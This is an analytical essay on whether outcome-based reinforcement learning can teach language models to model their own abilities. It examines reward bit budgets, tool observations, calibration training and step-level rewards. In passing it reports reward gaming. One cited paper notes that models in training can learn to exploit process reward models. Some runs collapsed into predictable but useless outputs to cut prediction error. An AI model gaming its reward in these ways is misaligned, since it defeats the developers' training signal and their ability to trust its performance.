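Nobody appears to have published the bit-counting objection to self-models as a whole, so the version here combines parts that are in print. Ord's essay supplies the count, but applies it to skills and doesn't mention self-models. Blandfort and Pawar write that nothing in pretraining or preference tuning rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies, although they don't extend the remark to reinforcement learning on outcomes. Put together, the argument has four premises:

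1. The reward supplies at most about one bit per episode.
2. A detailed self-model needs far more bits than the rewards of a whole run supply.
3. The reward is the only source from which this training could draw the information.
4. Most of the reward's bits go into doing the task better, and few into information about the model itself.

The conclusion is that reinforcement learning on outcomes cannot build a detailed self-model.

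The objection depends on every one of its premises. If an episode supplied one bit per token instead of one in total, 5.3 million episodes of 10,000 tokens would supply 53 billion bits, enough for everything in the table except the copy of the weights. If the self-model were small, one bit per episode would be enough to learn it. If the information could come from somewhere else, the rewards would only have to select it, which takes few bits.

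The fourth premise, that the task uses up nearly all the bits, is needed only to rule out detailed self-models that require fewer bits than the rewards supply in total. The first three premises already rule out any self-model that requires more, including a full copy of the model.

The premise that the reward is the only source also needs qualifying. The replay argument limits only what the final weights can contain about the checker's rule. This limit applies to pass rates, since they depend on that rule. But the argument puts no limit on what a model might learn about habits such as losing signs or writing long answers, because these are visible in the attempts themselves, whatever score they get.

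Kale and Dhami's experiment is an unusual test case because its rewards contain no outside information. In each of 30 rounds, the model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. Someone with the starting weights, seed examples, filtering rules and random numbers could compute every reward, so by the replay argument the rewards add zero bits. The models still improved. On SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 56.1 to 63.1 out of 100 and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 62.2 to 68.3.

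The improvement must have come from the weights and the seed examples. This counts against the only-source premise, but less than it might seem to, because SelfAware marks the same questions as unanswerable for every model. A higher score therefore needn't reflect knowledge of the particular model answering.

### Which self-models exceed the budget

General facts about the model take little information to store, but outcome rewards don't supply them. For example, a reward for solving a mathematics problem contains no information about who trained the model. Developers teach such facts through example answers, as the Olmo team did with its identity prompts.

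Storing a model's reliability on each of 1,000 types of task takes 3,000 bits, which is 0.06% of R1-Zero's ceiling of 5.3 million bits and 0.2% of the tighter figure of 1.4 million. Learning them takes 100,000 episodes, 100 for each type, or about 2% of the run. If R1-Zero's problems had been spread evenly over the 1,000 types, each type would have received 5,300 attempts. Even the MATH run, with 320,000 episodes, had about three times as many as needed. For this kind of self-model, the objection's premise about storage and sampling requirements is false.

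The list of 10 million outcomes exceeds the budget by only a factor of two, or seven on the tighter count, and a larger run could supply enough bits. But a run only supplies information about problems the model attempts, and a self-model is most useful on problems it has never seen. For those it has to generalise, as a readout would, and a readout's 8,000 bits are well within the budget. A copy of the weights would take 24,000 times R1-Zero's ceiling, so the premise clearly holds in that case.

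A model that estimates its chances before starting a problem needs a table of its reliability or a readout of its activations, and both are small enough to be practical. The premise about how much information a self-model requires rules out long lists and literal copies, which this model doesn't need.

Blandfort and Pawar found that the order of difficulty can even reverse, with models learning to predict their next response more easily than their general tendencies. They fine-tuned four models on about 30,000 examples to predict a property of their own next response, such as its second word. On categories of behaviour left out of training, accuracy rose from 34–62% to 65–74%. The same models hardly improved at stating how often they behave in a certain way across many situations. For Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation between stated and measured rates went from 0.18 to 0.19.

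Their explanation, which they label as interpretation, is that the model's activations already represent its response to a single prompt when it processes that prompt, so training only has to connect that representation to the output. A rate across situations does not appear in any single pass through the network, so the model would have to learn it as a separate fact, one family of situations at a time. If that is right, the 3,000-bit table is harder to acquire than a prediction for each of 10 million items, because the model can compute the predictions but training has to supply the table.

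### Whether the bits go to the task or to the self

For the kinds of self-knowledge that require few bits, the objection rests on the premise that learning the task uses nearly all the bits available. This premise looks wrong at first, because every pass or fail is also a sample of the model's own competence. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem pass, the model's success rate on it is probably around 25%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. The training procedure already computes this pass rate for every problem in every batch.

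The way the update uses the group average supports the premise. The average affects the size of the advantages, but no part of the update makes the model more likely to produce a true statement such as "I solve about a quarter of these." A group in which all 16 attempts fail rules out pass rates above about 17% with 95% confidence, which is good evidence of incompetence, but it produces no update.

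PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the reward. The value model is a model of the first network's competence and learns from the same rewards, so the bits are good enough to teach predictions of success. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's method, GRPO, does without the value model. Neither method trains the language model itself to predict its success, since PPO puts the predictions in a separate network and GRPO keeps only an average of the rewards.

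A self-model could still form indirectly if having one raised the score. *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* gives the example of a reasoning model that faces a question that is too hard for it, notices that it doesn't know the answer and says so instead of making one up. Reinforcement learning would strengthen this noticing only if the reward gave credit for admitting ignorance or for accurately stating confidence. A plain pass-or-fail reward favours guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess is sometimes right.

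Choices between methods are a better way for rewards to teach a model about itself. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem 60% of the time by hand and 80% of the time by writing a program. The updates will push it towards writing programs. A model with the opposite strengths would learn the opposite habit, so the habit contains information about the model's own abilities, which the model uses when it picks a method. If a self-model is information about itself that a model can use *or* report, this habit is part of one. The same bit teaches the model about both the task and itself, so the premise is wrong to treat the two as competing for bits.

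A model can have a habit like this without being able to describe it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that training on a narrow reward has little effect on other tasks, or makes the model slightly worse at them. If describing its own habits is one of those tasks, outcome rewards would leave the model about as good at it as before.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to behave in a certain way can also improve its descriptions of that behavior. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on 500 questions so that the first or second word of each answer was a label randomly assigned from a set of 50. When asked afterwards what its first word was likely to be, the model chose the right label more often than before, although the training had never included such a question. The setup makes this easy, since the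 experimenters allowed only the 50 labels as answers. The paper's explanation is that a model that has linked a prompt to a label produces the label when someone asks about the prompt. That requires an association between two texts but no information about the model itself.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) uses a stricter test. It counts a model as introspecting only if the model's answers to questions about language predict its own probabilities for sentences better than they predict those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. The models it tested had no special training in predicting themselves, and they failed. Pretraining on a great deal of language had not by itself taught them to report what they had learned.

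Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, come closest to tracking what outcome rewards teach a model about itself. They trained a small Qwen mathematics model with GRPO on 8,890 problems and fitted new probes to versions of the model saved during training. The probe for how hard a problem is for people improved along with the model's test accuracy, while the probe for how hard a problem is for language models got worse. The second result is weak evidence against the model learning its own limits, because the labels for machine difficulty came from other language models' results, and the trained model may have become less like them. The experiment leaves open whether the model's own pass rate became easier or harder to read with a probe.

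Rewards can teach a model to predict its own behaviour when they depend on the accuracy of its predictions. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) built a benchmark of checkable questions that a model answers about its own behaviour, such as whether a particular edit to a prompt would change its final answer. Current models showed some ability to answer these questions but made systematic mistakes on simple cases. Reinforcement learning on such questions raised overall scores in three families of open models, with some transfer to kinds of question left out of training. Zeng and colleagues caution that the improvement doesn't consistently look like introspection, because a model may get better at these questions without privileged access to its own decision process.

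So the premise about where the bits go is largely right about what a model can *report*. Ordinary outcome rewards contain information about the model's competence, but nothing in the update trains the model to state it. The premise is much weaker as a claim about what a model can *use*, because a model that learns from reward to use the method that works better for it has learned something about itself.

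### A moving target

Training also changes the model that the self-model describes, so a success rate measured in the first week of a run may be wrong by the third. Useful self-knowledge is especially likely to become outdated. If a model learns to check for sign errors because it often makes them, it will soon make fewer, and it will no longer be true that it often makes sign errors.

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Let $G(M)$ be the model that results from fine-tuning the original model on a record of how model $M$ behaves. The new model's description of itself is accurate only if $G(M)$ still behaves as $M$ did. They tested this with a measure of how readily a model agrees. One round of fine-tuning shifted Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour by 0.27 on average, and the tuned model partly described its behaviour before tuning. Gemma-4-31B shifted by only 0.05 and came close to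 a fixed point. These supervised runs taught only self-description, so they show how much the behaviour being described can change even when training isn't intended to change it.

Reinforcement learning is designed to change how often a model solves a problem. Li and colleagues tracked 1,495 school arithmetic problems through a GRPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, sampling 32 attempts at each problem at 14 checkpoints. The average success rate rose from 65.5% to 79.8%. By the end, the rate on a typical problem differed from its starting value by 15.8 percentage points. Of the 270 problems that the model solved between 37.5% and 62.5% of the time at the start, only 56 were still in that range.

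By the end of this run, a self-model from the start would have been badly out of date but easy to correct. The average absolute change was 15.8 points and the average net rise was 14.2, so nearly all the movement was upwards. The problems also stayed in largely the same order of difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between start and finish. A self-model that kept its old ranking and raised its estimates, most of all in the middle of the range, would have recovered much of the lost accuracy. Some of the remaining disorder is sampling noise, because each measurement is based on 32 attempts and has a standard error of up to 9 points.

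A learner could keep up with its changing success rates only if it could measure them fast enough. R1-Zero's training collected about 650 batches of 8,192 attempts. With 1,000 types of task, each batch would contain about eight attempts per type, so collecting a hundred attempts per type would take about 12 batches. R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose by 62 points over the run. If the rise had been steady, accuracy would have changed by a little more than one point every 12 batches, well below the five-point sampling error for a hundred attempts. Early in a run, when gains usually come faster, the estimates would lag further behind.

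The run also has enough episodes to keep the table up to date. If every rate climbed 62 points, it would pass through five of the eight levels, and relearning the whole table each time would take 15,000 bits and 500,000 episodes, under a tenth of the run. This assumes a learner that keeps a running record of its results, as a value model effectively does. The policy gradient keeps no such record, so any table that did form in the weights would get no direct correction when it went out of date.

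## Whether long rollouts supply what the reward does not

A natural reply to the objection is that an episode contains much more than its reward. The model writes ten thousand tokens, runs commands, reads error messages and corrects its own mistakes, so it seems strange that it could learn only one bit from all this. The reply combines four claims: longer episodes carry more reward information, tools bring in outside information, the model learns from samples of its own behaviour, and learning about itself takes computation more than information. Length by itself adds nothing, but tools can add a great deal. Whether the claims about behaviour and computation hold depends on what the training procedure does with the text.

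### Length alone

A longer attempt spreads the same reward, at most one bit, over more tokens. If the model's choice of each token had half a bit of entropy, an attempt of 10,000 tokens would contain 5,000 bits, but those bits come from the random numbers used to sample the tokens and carry no information about the task.

Longer rollouts can help indirectly by changing the pass rate. If longer reasoning raises the pass rate from 5% to 50%, the average information in the reward increases from 0.29 bits to the maximum of one bit.

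### Text the model did not write

An agent that searches the web or runs programs also reads text from outside, such as retrieved passages, file listings and error messages. Researchers call these observations. Replaying such a run would also require knowing what the tools returned, so the bound needs a second term for each episode:

$$I(F;W_n\mid W_0,X,Z)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[H(R_i\mid W_0,X,Z)+H(O_i\mid W_0,X,Z)\big].$$

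Here $F$ stands for the whole unknown environment, including the checker's rule, and $O_i$ is everything the tools return in episode $i$.

The new term can be hundreds of times larger than the old one. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict the output of a computer's command line. On one set of tasks, Qwen3-8B's average error was 0.29 per token, or about 0.42 bits if the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual. At that rate, 1,000 tokens of output would give the model about 420 bits of new information.

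Many individual tool outputs carry almost no new information. *ObsSpec* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used a model with only 0.6 billion weights to guess what a tool would return, so that the agent could start its next step early. On command-line tasks, the guess matched the real output exactly in 66.4% of attempts.

### Why training usually leaves observations out

For the information to matter here, it has to reach the weights, and most training procedures apply the policy gradient only to tokens that the model wrote. They use a mask $m_t$, which is 1 for the model's own tokens and 0 for observations, so that one attempt contributes

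$$A\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

*Search-R1* (2025), a method for training models to use a search engine, applies this mask to retrieved passages. Without the mask, a passing attempt would make the model more likely to generate those passages itself, and a failing attempt would make it less likely to, even though the model did not write them. The problem would probably be worst for error messages, because if they appear mostly in failing attempts, the update would make the model less likely to predict them. *VerlTool* (2025) adds that observations are off-policy and can destabilise training, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, still treats the mask as a firm rule.

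The measured benefit of masking is modest. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 36.1% on seven question-answering tests with the mask and 34.5% without it. Masking also helped in *SSRL* (2025), where the model wrote its own "search results" instead of retrieving them. The off-policy explanation can't fully explain the benefit, because the model in that experiment had written every token.

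Masked observations still affect the update because they stay in the context that the model's later tokens depend on. For example, a program might fail with a message about a missing package, after which the model installs the package and the tests pass. The update then makes the model more likely to install a package after a similar message. The weights now contain some information about the environment, even though the model was never trained to predict the message.

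But this only happens when the advantage isn't zero. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, the mask removes the observations from the loss and the zero advantages remove everything else. Shrivastava and colleagues report that often fewer than 15% of Qwen3-8B's attempts solved their task, so much of what the terminal returned had little or no effect.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) separated these effects in a small, controlled setting. A network of about 63,000 weights received a binary number one digit at a time and chose about half of the digits. It was rewarded only if the final number was divisible by five, so it did best by tracking the remainder. Allchin then tested how accurately a linear probe could read the remainder from the network, compared with always guessing the most common one. With the reward alone, the probe beat guessing by 14 percentage points. When an extra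 symbol revealed the remainder on about a tenth of the steps, the gain rose to 38 points, although the network was not trained to predict that symbol. Training it to do so raised the gain to 47 points.

So most of the improvement came from having the observations in the context. This is partly because the extra symbol made the remainder easier to track, and the network might have done better with it even if the updates had carried no more information.

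### Training a model to predict what its tools return

ECHO keeps the usual policy gradient and adds a second term, weighted at 0.05, that trains the model to predict terminal output. This term ignores the reward, so it treats output from failed and successful attempts alike. ECHO therefore doesn't contradict the case for masking observations, which is a case against multiplying them by an advantage.

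*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ECHO method on Qwen models already fine-tuned on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions. The table gives success rates after GRPO reinforcement learning with and without observation prediction.

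| Starting model | Test | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-14B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 5.17% | 10.79% |
| Qwen3-8B after about 15,000 expert demonstrations | TerminalBench-2.0 | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-4B after 50,000 recorded sessions | TerminalBench-2.0 | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after 50,000 recorded sessions | TerminalBench-2.0 | 12.3% | 9.6% |
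| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 80.6% |

The doubling in the first two rows, from 2.70% to 5.17%, is only a rise from 12 to 23 passes in 445 attempts, since Shrivastava and colleagues made five attempts at each of the 89 difficult command-line tasks in TerminalBench-2.0. On 100 easier tasks like those in training, the 8B model's pass rate rose from 54.9% to 63.7%. The gain on TerminalBench-2.0 nearly vanished when the model had already learned from expert demonstrations. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment, the 8B model did worse on single attempts but slightly better when allowed 16 attempts per task. These results suggest that observation prediction mainly teaches a model how terminals respond, and helps less if the model has already learned this.

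Zhang and colleagues also moved the prediction to an earlier stage. They trained models on both the actions and the observations in the recorded sessions, then applied GRPO with no prediction term. The 4B model reached 7.2%, against 5.6% for one fine-tuned on actions alone. The 8B model's single-attempt rate fell from 12.3% to 11.0%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 23.6% to 27.0%. Fine-tuning on actions alone had made the models worse at predicting terminal output.

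Observations can also change behaviour without any reward. Shrivastava and colleagues took their best 8B model, switched off the reward and trained it for another 100 steps only to predict terminal output. Its success rate rose by 10.0 and 5.2 points on two unfamiliar sets of tasks and fell by 3.9 points on a third. These are the best changes at any point in each run, so they make the method look slightly better than it is.

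Much of an observation is not worth learning. It may contain random identifiers that no model could predict, and the usual prediction loss pushes hardest on those tokens. If the model gave a token a probability of 1%, the push on that token's score is 0.99 under the usual loss. Lu and colleagues used a loss for which the push is 0.01 × 0.99, a hundred times smaller. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* that the next observation may also leave out what the agent most needs to know for its decision. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* that a predicted observation doesn't show whether success has become more likely.

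For self-models, the main limitation is that observations are mostly about the environment. ECHO cut Qwen3-8B's prediction error from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, while GRPO alone barely changed it. But the commands in that test came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so the improvement was in predicting how terminals behave. Some observations do contain information about the model itself. To predict the output of a test run on its own code, a model has to estimate whether the code works, and a model that often makes a certain mistake would learn to expect the matching error message. These experiments measured task success and prediction error, so it remains unclear whether this gives a model a better general sense of its own ability.

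A model that acts can also reduce its prediction error by making its surroundings easier to predict. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the weight of the prediction term to 0.2, some runs collapsed into attempts whose output was predictable but useless for the task. Active inference predicts this sort of behaviour.

### A rollout as a sample of the model's own behaviour

Every episode also shows how the model behaves, including how often it loses a sign or gives up early. But without a reward, training on this text teaches the model nothing about itself on average.

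The proof takes three lines. The probabilities of all possible outputs $y$ to a prompt $x$ add up to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of the sum is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

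Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

The left side is an average over the model's own outputs, each weighted by how often the model produces it. Each common output pushes the model's parameters slightly towards making that output more likely, each rare output pushes harder, and the pushes cancel in the average.

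Take a model with a single adjustable number $\theta$ that answers A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and B otherwise. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B. Suppose that $p=0.8$. The model answers A 80% of the time, and each A pushes $\theta$ up by 0.2. It answers B 20% of the time, and each B pushes $\theta$ down by 0.8. The average push is

$$0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0.$$

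Now let A be the right answer. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantage is +0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, and the average push becomes

$$0.8\times0.2\times0.2+0.2\times(-0.8)\times(-0.8)=0.16.$$

The model now learns to answer A more often, and it does so only because the advantages differ.

A single unrewarded sample does move the weights, and a run of lucky As would make A more likely for no good reason. That is drift, since the next run could as easily go the other way. (The cancellation is exact only when the current model wrote the samples, with its probabilities unaltered, and when nobody has filtered them.)

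The identity has an important exception. It applies when the model trains on its output in the same context that produced it, but not when the output becomes the answer to a different question. Suppose that the same model, when someone asks which answer it would give, predicts A only half of the time. Training this prediction on the model's actual answers gives an average push of

$$0.8\times0.5-0.2\times0.5=+0.3,$$

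and the push reaches zero only when the model predicts A 80% of the time. Blandfort and Pawar did something like this when they fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own next responses. So a model's rollouts do contain the data for a self-model, but outcome training never puts the data in a form that would teach it one.

### Information against computation

The last example used no outside information. The weights already determined that the model would answer A 80% of the time, and training only made the model able to report this. The strongest point in the reply from long rollouts is that a model's habits follow from its weights, so it could learn about them through computation alone.

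The bound on bits does not cover this kind of learning because ordinary information theory ignores how much computation it takes to draw a conclusion. If two people know the product of two very large prime numbers, the product already determines the factors, so neither person can give the other any information about them in the technical sense. In practice, if one of them knew the factors and told the other, that would save the other more computation than anyone could carry out.

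*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the standard measures fail for learners with limited computation, and proposes a measure called epiplexity for the structure that such a learner can extract from data. To define it, consider every model $P$ that runs within a fixed computing budget, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the size of the model in bits and the second term is the number of bits needed to describe the data $X$ with the model's help. Epiplexity is the size of the chosen model, as *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) explains. Numbers from a good pseudorandom generator have almost none. A short program produces them, but a learner with limited computation can't find that program, so to the learner they look like noise. A record of a model's own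 behaviour could have a lot, because the weights determine the pattern and yet the model has no cheap way to work it out.

Go is the standard example of learning from computation. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random weights. Anyone with the rules, the starting weights and the random numbers used in training could compute every game and its winner, so by the replay argument the results added no outside information. AlphaZero still became stronger than any human player. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives it as one of several cases in which computation appears to create information.

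But AlphaZero had a training signal that language models usually lack. Before each move, it searched through many possible continuations, and the search usually found better moves than the network would have picked on its own. Training then pushed the network's probability for each move towards the share of the search devoted to that move. Go has 362 possible moves, one for each of the 361 points on the board plus the option to pass, so a target that picked out a single move could carry up to $\log_2 362$, or 8.5 bits. Over a game of 200 moves, that is up to 1,700 bits, compared with one bit for the result.

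The Go example therefore supports only part of the reply. It shows that a learner can acquire a great deal from its own computation if something turns that computation into detailed targets, as search did for AlphaZero. For a self-model, the equivalent would be to run the model many times, record what it does and train it to predict the record. The usual outcome training includes the many runs but not the recording or the training to predict it.

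More computation doesn't always give a learner more to learn, either. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) estimated the epiplexity of tasks that one language model wrote for another to solve. In one comparison, stronger task-writers produced more learnable material. But experiments the paper calls preliminary suggest that strengthening the writer alone may reduce it, so the two models have to improve together.

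### A self-model that lasts for one episode

A model might build a self-model during an episode instead of relying on one that training stored in its weights. If it has made two sign errors in the last thousand tokens, both are in its context, and it can check the next line more carefully without any change to its weights.

This would avoid most of the storage problem. The weights would need to store only a general habit, such as reviewing earlier errors before a risky step, and the context would supply the details. A few bits might be enough to select such a habit if the pretrained model already shows it sometimes. Outcome rewards could also strengthen it, since attempts in which the model catches its errors pass more often.

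Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models learn from their own record in this way. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, and the model gained one dollar for each success and lost one dollar for each failure. They picked the tasks so the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. The model estimated its chances, then accepted or declined, and the outcomes of the contracts it accepted stayed in its context. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, the rate that perfect self-knowledge would give, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero.

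The successful models learned fairly little. Their profits rose mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, and they got only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. That is about as much as they could learn from eight earlier results, because by the formula for measuring a rate, eight passes and fails give only about one bit of information about the overall success rate. All of the models remained overconfident.

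Working through long tasks didn't much improve models' estimates of their own success. Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models real software repairs with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked after every call how likely the model was to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models got to know each task. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their answer than after the first call. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so more recent ones may do better.

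Training can improve these estimates if the reward depends on their accuracy. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents that state their confidence at each step of an ALFWorld task and are rewarded for how well it matches the final outcome. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agents solved as many tasks as before. The outcome labels were the same passes and fails that ordinary training uses, so those few bits were enough to improve calibration when they were used to score the agents' predictions.

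The trained agent recognised from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its improvement therefore came mostly from knowledge it had before the episode began. A self-model built from errors during the attempt should instead have improved as the attempt went on.

### Why longer tasks make self-knowledge valuable but no easier to learn

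Longer tasks make self-knowledge more useful. Suppose a model makes a fatal error on 1% of steps, and knowing its own weaknesses would let it catch half of these errors. On a 10-step task, this would raise the pass rate from 90% to 95%. On a 100-step task, the pass rate would rise from 37% to 61%, a gain about five times as large in percentage points.

The benefit of the self-knowledge is five times larger at 100 steps than at 10, which makes it easier to detect in the rewards, but each reward takes ten times as many steps to get. Distinguishing attempts that use the self-knowledge from those that don't, with a difference of two standard errors, takes about 240 attempts of each kind at 10 steps and about 33 at 100 steps. That is about 2,400 steps of each kind for the short task and 3,300 for the long one, so the larger benefit still takes more steps to detect.

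With 1,000 steps, the self-knowledge would raise the pass rate from 0.004% to 0.7%, more than a hundredfold. Even then, about 90% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no pass and so produce no update.

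## Whether denser rewards lift the limit

A failed attempt of 1,000 steps may still contain 990 good ones. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't show which steps were good, but developers can choose feedback that does. The table gives the most information that several kinds of feedback could carry for an attempt of 10,000 tokens in 20 steps. The actual amount is usually much lower.

| Feedback | Most it can carry per attempt | What it describes |
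|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | whether the attempt succeeded |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 3.5 bits | how good the result is |
| Right or wrong for each step | 20 bits | which steps were sound |
| A teacher model's probability for each token | 160,000 bits | what the teacher would have written |
| A written comment of 100 tokens | about 100 to 300 bits | whatever the comment is about |
| Pass or fail, compared with the model's stated confidence | 1 bit | how well the model judged its own chances |

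The teacher's figure assumes 16 bits for each probability. The figure for comments uses the earlier estimates of 1 to 3 bits per token of text.

### Graded scores

A reward with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. If a program passes seven of ten tests, a checker can score it 0.7 instead of 0. This gives eleven possible values, or at most about 3.5 bits. Partial credit also lets many of the groups in which every attempt fails produce an update, because the advantages differ when the 16 programs pass different numbers of tests.

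A reward that can take more values doesn't always carry more information about the task. *Learning to Think* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards on two reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights each, using five sets of mathematics problems. Pass-or-fail training with GRPO raised the average accuracy of one model from 54.5% to 55.0% and of the other from 44.9% to 46.0%. A reward that penalised length could take many more values, but training with it lowered the averages to 50.8% and 42.0%. Anyone who has the attempt can count its tokens, so by the replay argument the penalty adds no information about the answer key, only the developers' preference for short answers.

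### Scores for each step

A process reward scores the intermediate steps of an attempt and adds up the scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$R_{\text{proc}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(x,z_{1:t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $z_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ steps and $r_t$ is the score for step $t$. The scores can come from people, from a program that knows the right steps, or from a trained scorer called a process reward model.

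Twenty right-or-wrong scores would carry 20 bits only if each were independent of the others and equally likely to be right or wrong. In practice they are correlated, because a step that builds on an error is usually wrong too. *AutoPSV* (2024) labels steps automatically, based on where the first error occurs. If that location determines every label, a 20-step attempt has only 21 possible patterns, one for each possible location and one for no error. The ceiling then falls from 20 bits to $\log_2 21$, or about 4.4 bits.

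The source of the scores matters more than their number. Human labels add outside information. Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of mathematical solutions and used the labels to train a verifier that rates candidate solutions. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% over a verifier trained on final answers.

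Human labels are expensive, so many scorers learn from outcomes instead. *AutoPSV* includes a theorem about what they learn: the score for a partial solution estimates the probability that it will end in a correct answer. Such a scorer cannot know more about the task than those outcomes told it. Suppose that it learns from 100,000 passes and fails and then scores 20 steps in each of a million attempts. It produces 20 million scores, but they contain at most 100,000 bits from outside, by the same data processing inequality that limits the model's weights. (If the scorer started out as a stronger model, that model's knowledge comes in as well.)

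DeepSeek reported in 2025 that process rewards were hard to use, and *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar difficulty. It describes splitting reasoning into steps by sentences, line breaks or special markers, and scoring the steps with a language model, with fixed rules or by their entropy. None of these designs helped at any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. A plausible scoring rule worked for only one kind of task, since linear algebra needed a very different rule from logical inference.

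Results since then look better where the right steps are known in advance. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) trained models on logic tasks with a reward that gave weight $\lambda$ to matching the reference steps and $1-\lambda$ to getting the final answer right. With $\lambda=0$, the models became worse than they had been after pretraining at abductive tasks, which ask for the explanation behind some observations. Setting $\lambda=0.2$ was enough to reverse this.

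Step rewards are still difficult to use for tasks without reference steps. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that process reward models can be biased or badly calibrated, and that the model in training can learn to exploit them. It proposes letting the outcome checker control when step scores count. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), step feedback can also make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long.

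The benefit of step scores depends on the learning algorithm too. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network to find paths through a random map of 100 places, where each possible link existed with probability 0.15. They used Q-learning, which sets the value of a step to its immediate reward plus the best value available afterwards. When only complete, valid paths earned a reward, accuracy fell to nearly zero because good and bad steps towards the same goal converged to the same value. With +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step along a missing link, the network recovered the map and found paths between new pairs of places much better than a network trained with policy gradients.

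Each check for a missing link carries up to 0.61 bits about the map, so these step scores added outside information. But the policy gradient had reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs from outcomes alone. The collapse came from combining outcome rewards with Q-learning, which isn't usually used to train language models.

### Rewards for progress

*Learning to Think* rewards progress without a separate scorer. It cuts an attempt into segments and gives segment $k$ the reward

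$$r_k=\big[J(s_k,z_k)-J(s_k)\big]-\beta\big[I(\theta_k;s_k)-I(\theta_{k-1};s_{k-1})\big].$$

Here $s_k$ is the prompt with everything written before the segment, $z_k$ is the segment, and $J$ is the model's probability of getting the right answer from that point. The first bracket is how much the segment raised this probability, and the method uses this increase to estimate the information gained about the answer. The second bracket is a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for how much detail about this particular text the weights $\theta$ would absorb.

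The first brackets add up to the final reward minus the starting pass rate. Suppose the probability of success starts at 0.25 and goes to 0.40, then 0.30, then 1. The three segments earn +0.15, −0.10 and +0.70, for a total of +0.75, the same advantage that each correct attempt received when 4 of 16 attempts passed. So apart from the penalty, the method divides the whole attempt's advantage among its segments.

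Dividing credit well within an attempt is useful because a false start in a correct attempt now loses credit instead of gaining it. The two models reached average accuracies of 57.8% and 49.2%, compared with 55.0% and 46.0% for GRPO, and used about half as many tokens. The best competing process reward reached 55.9% and 47.1%.

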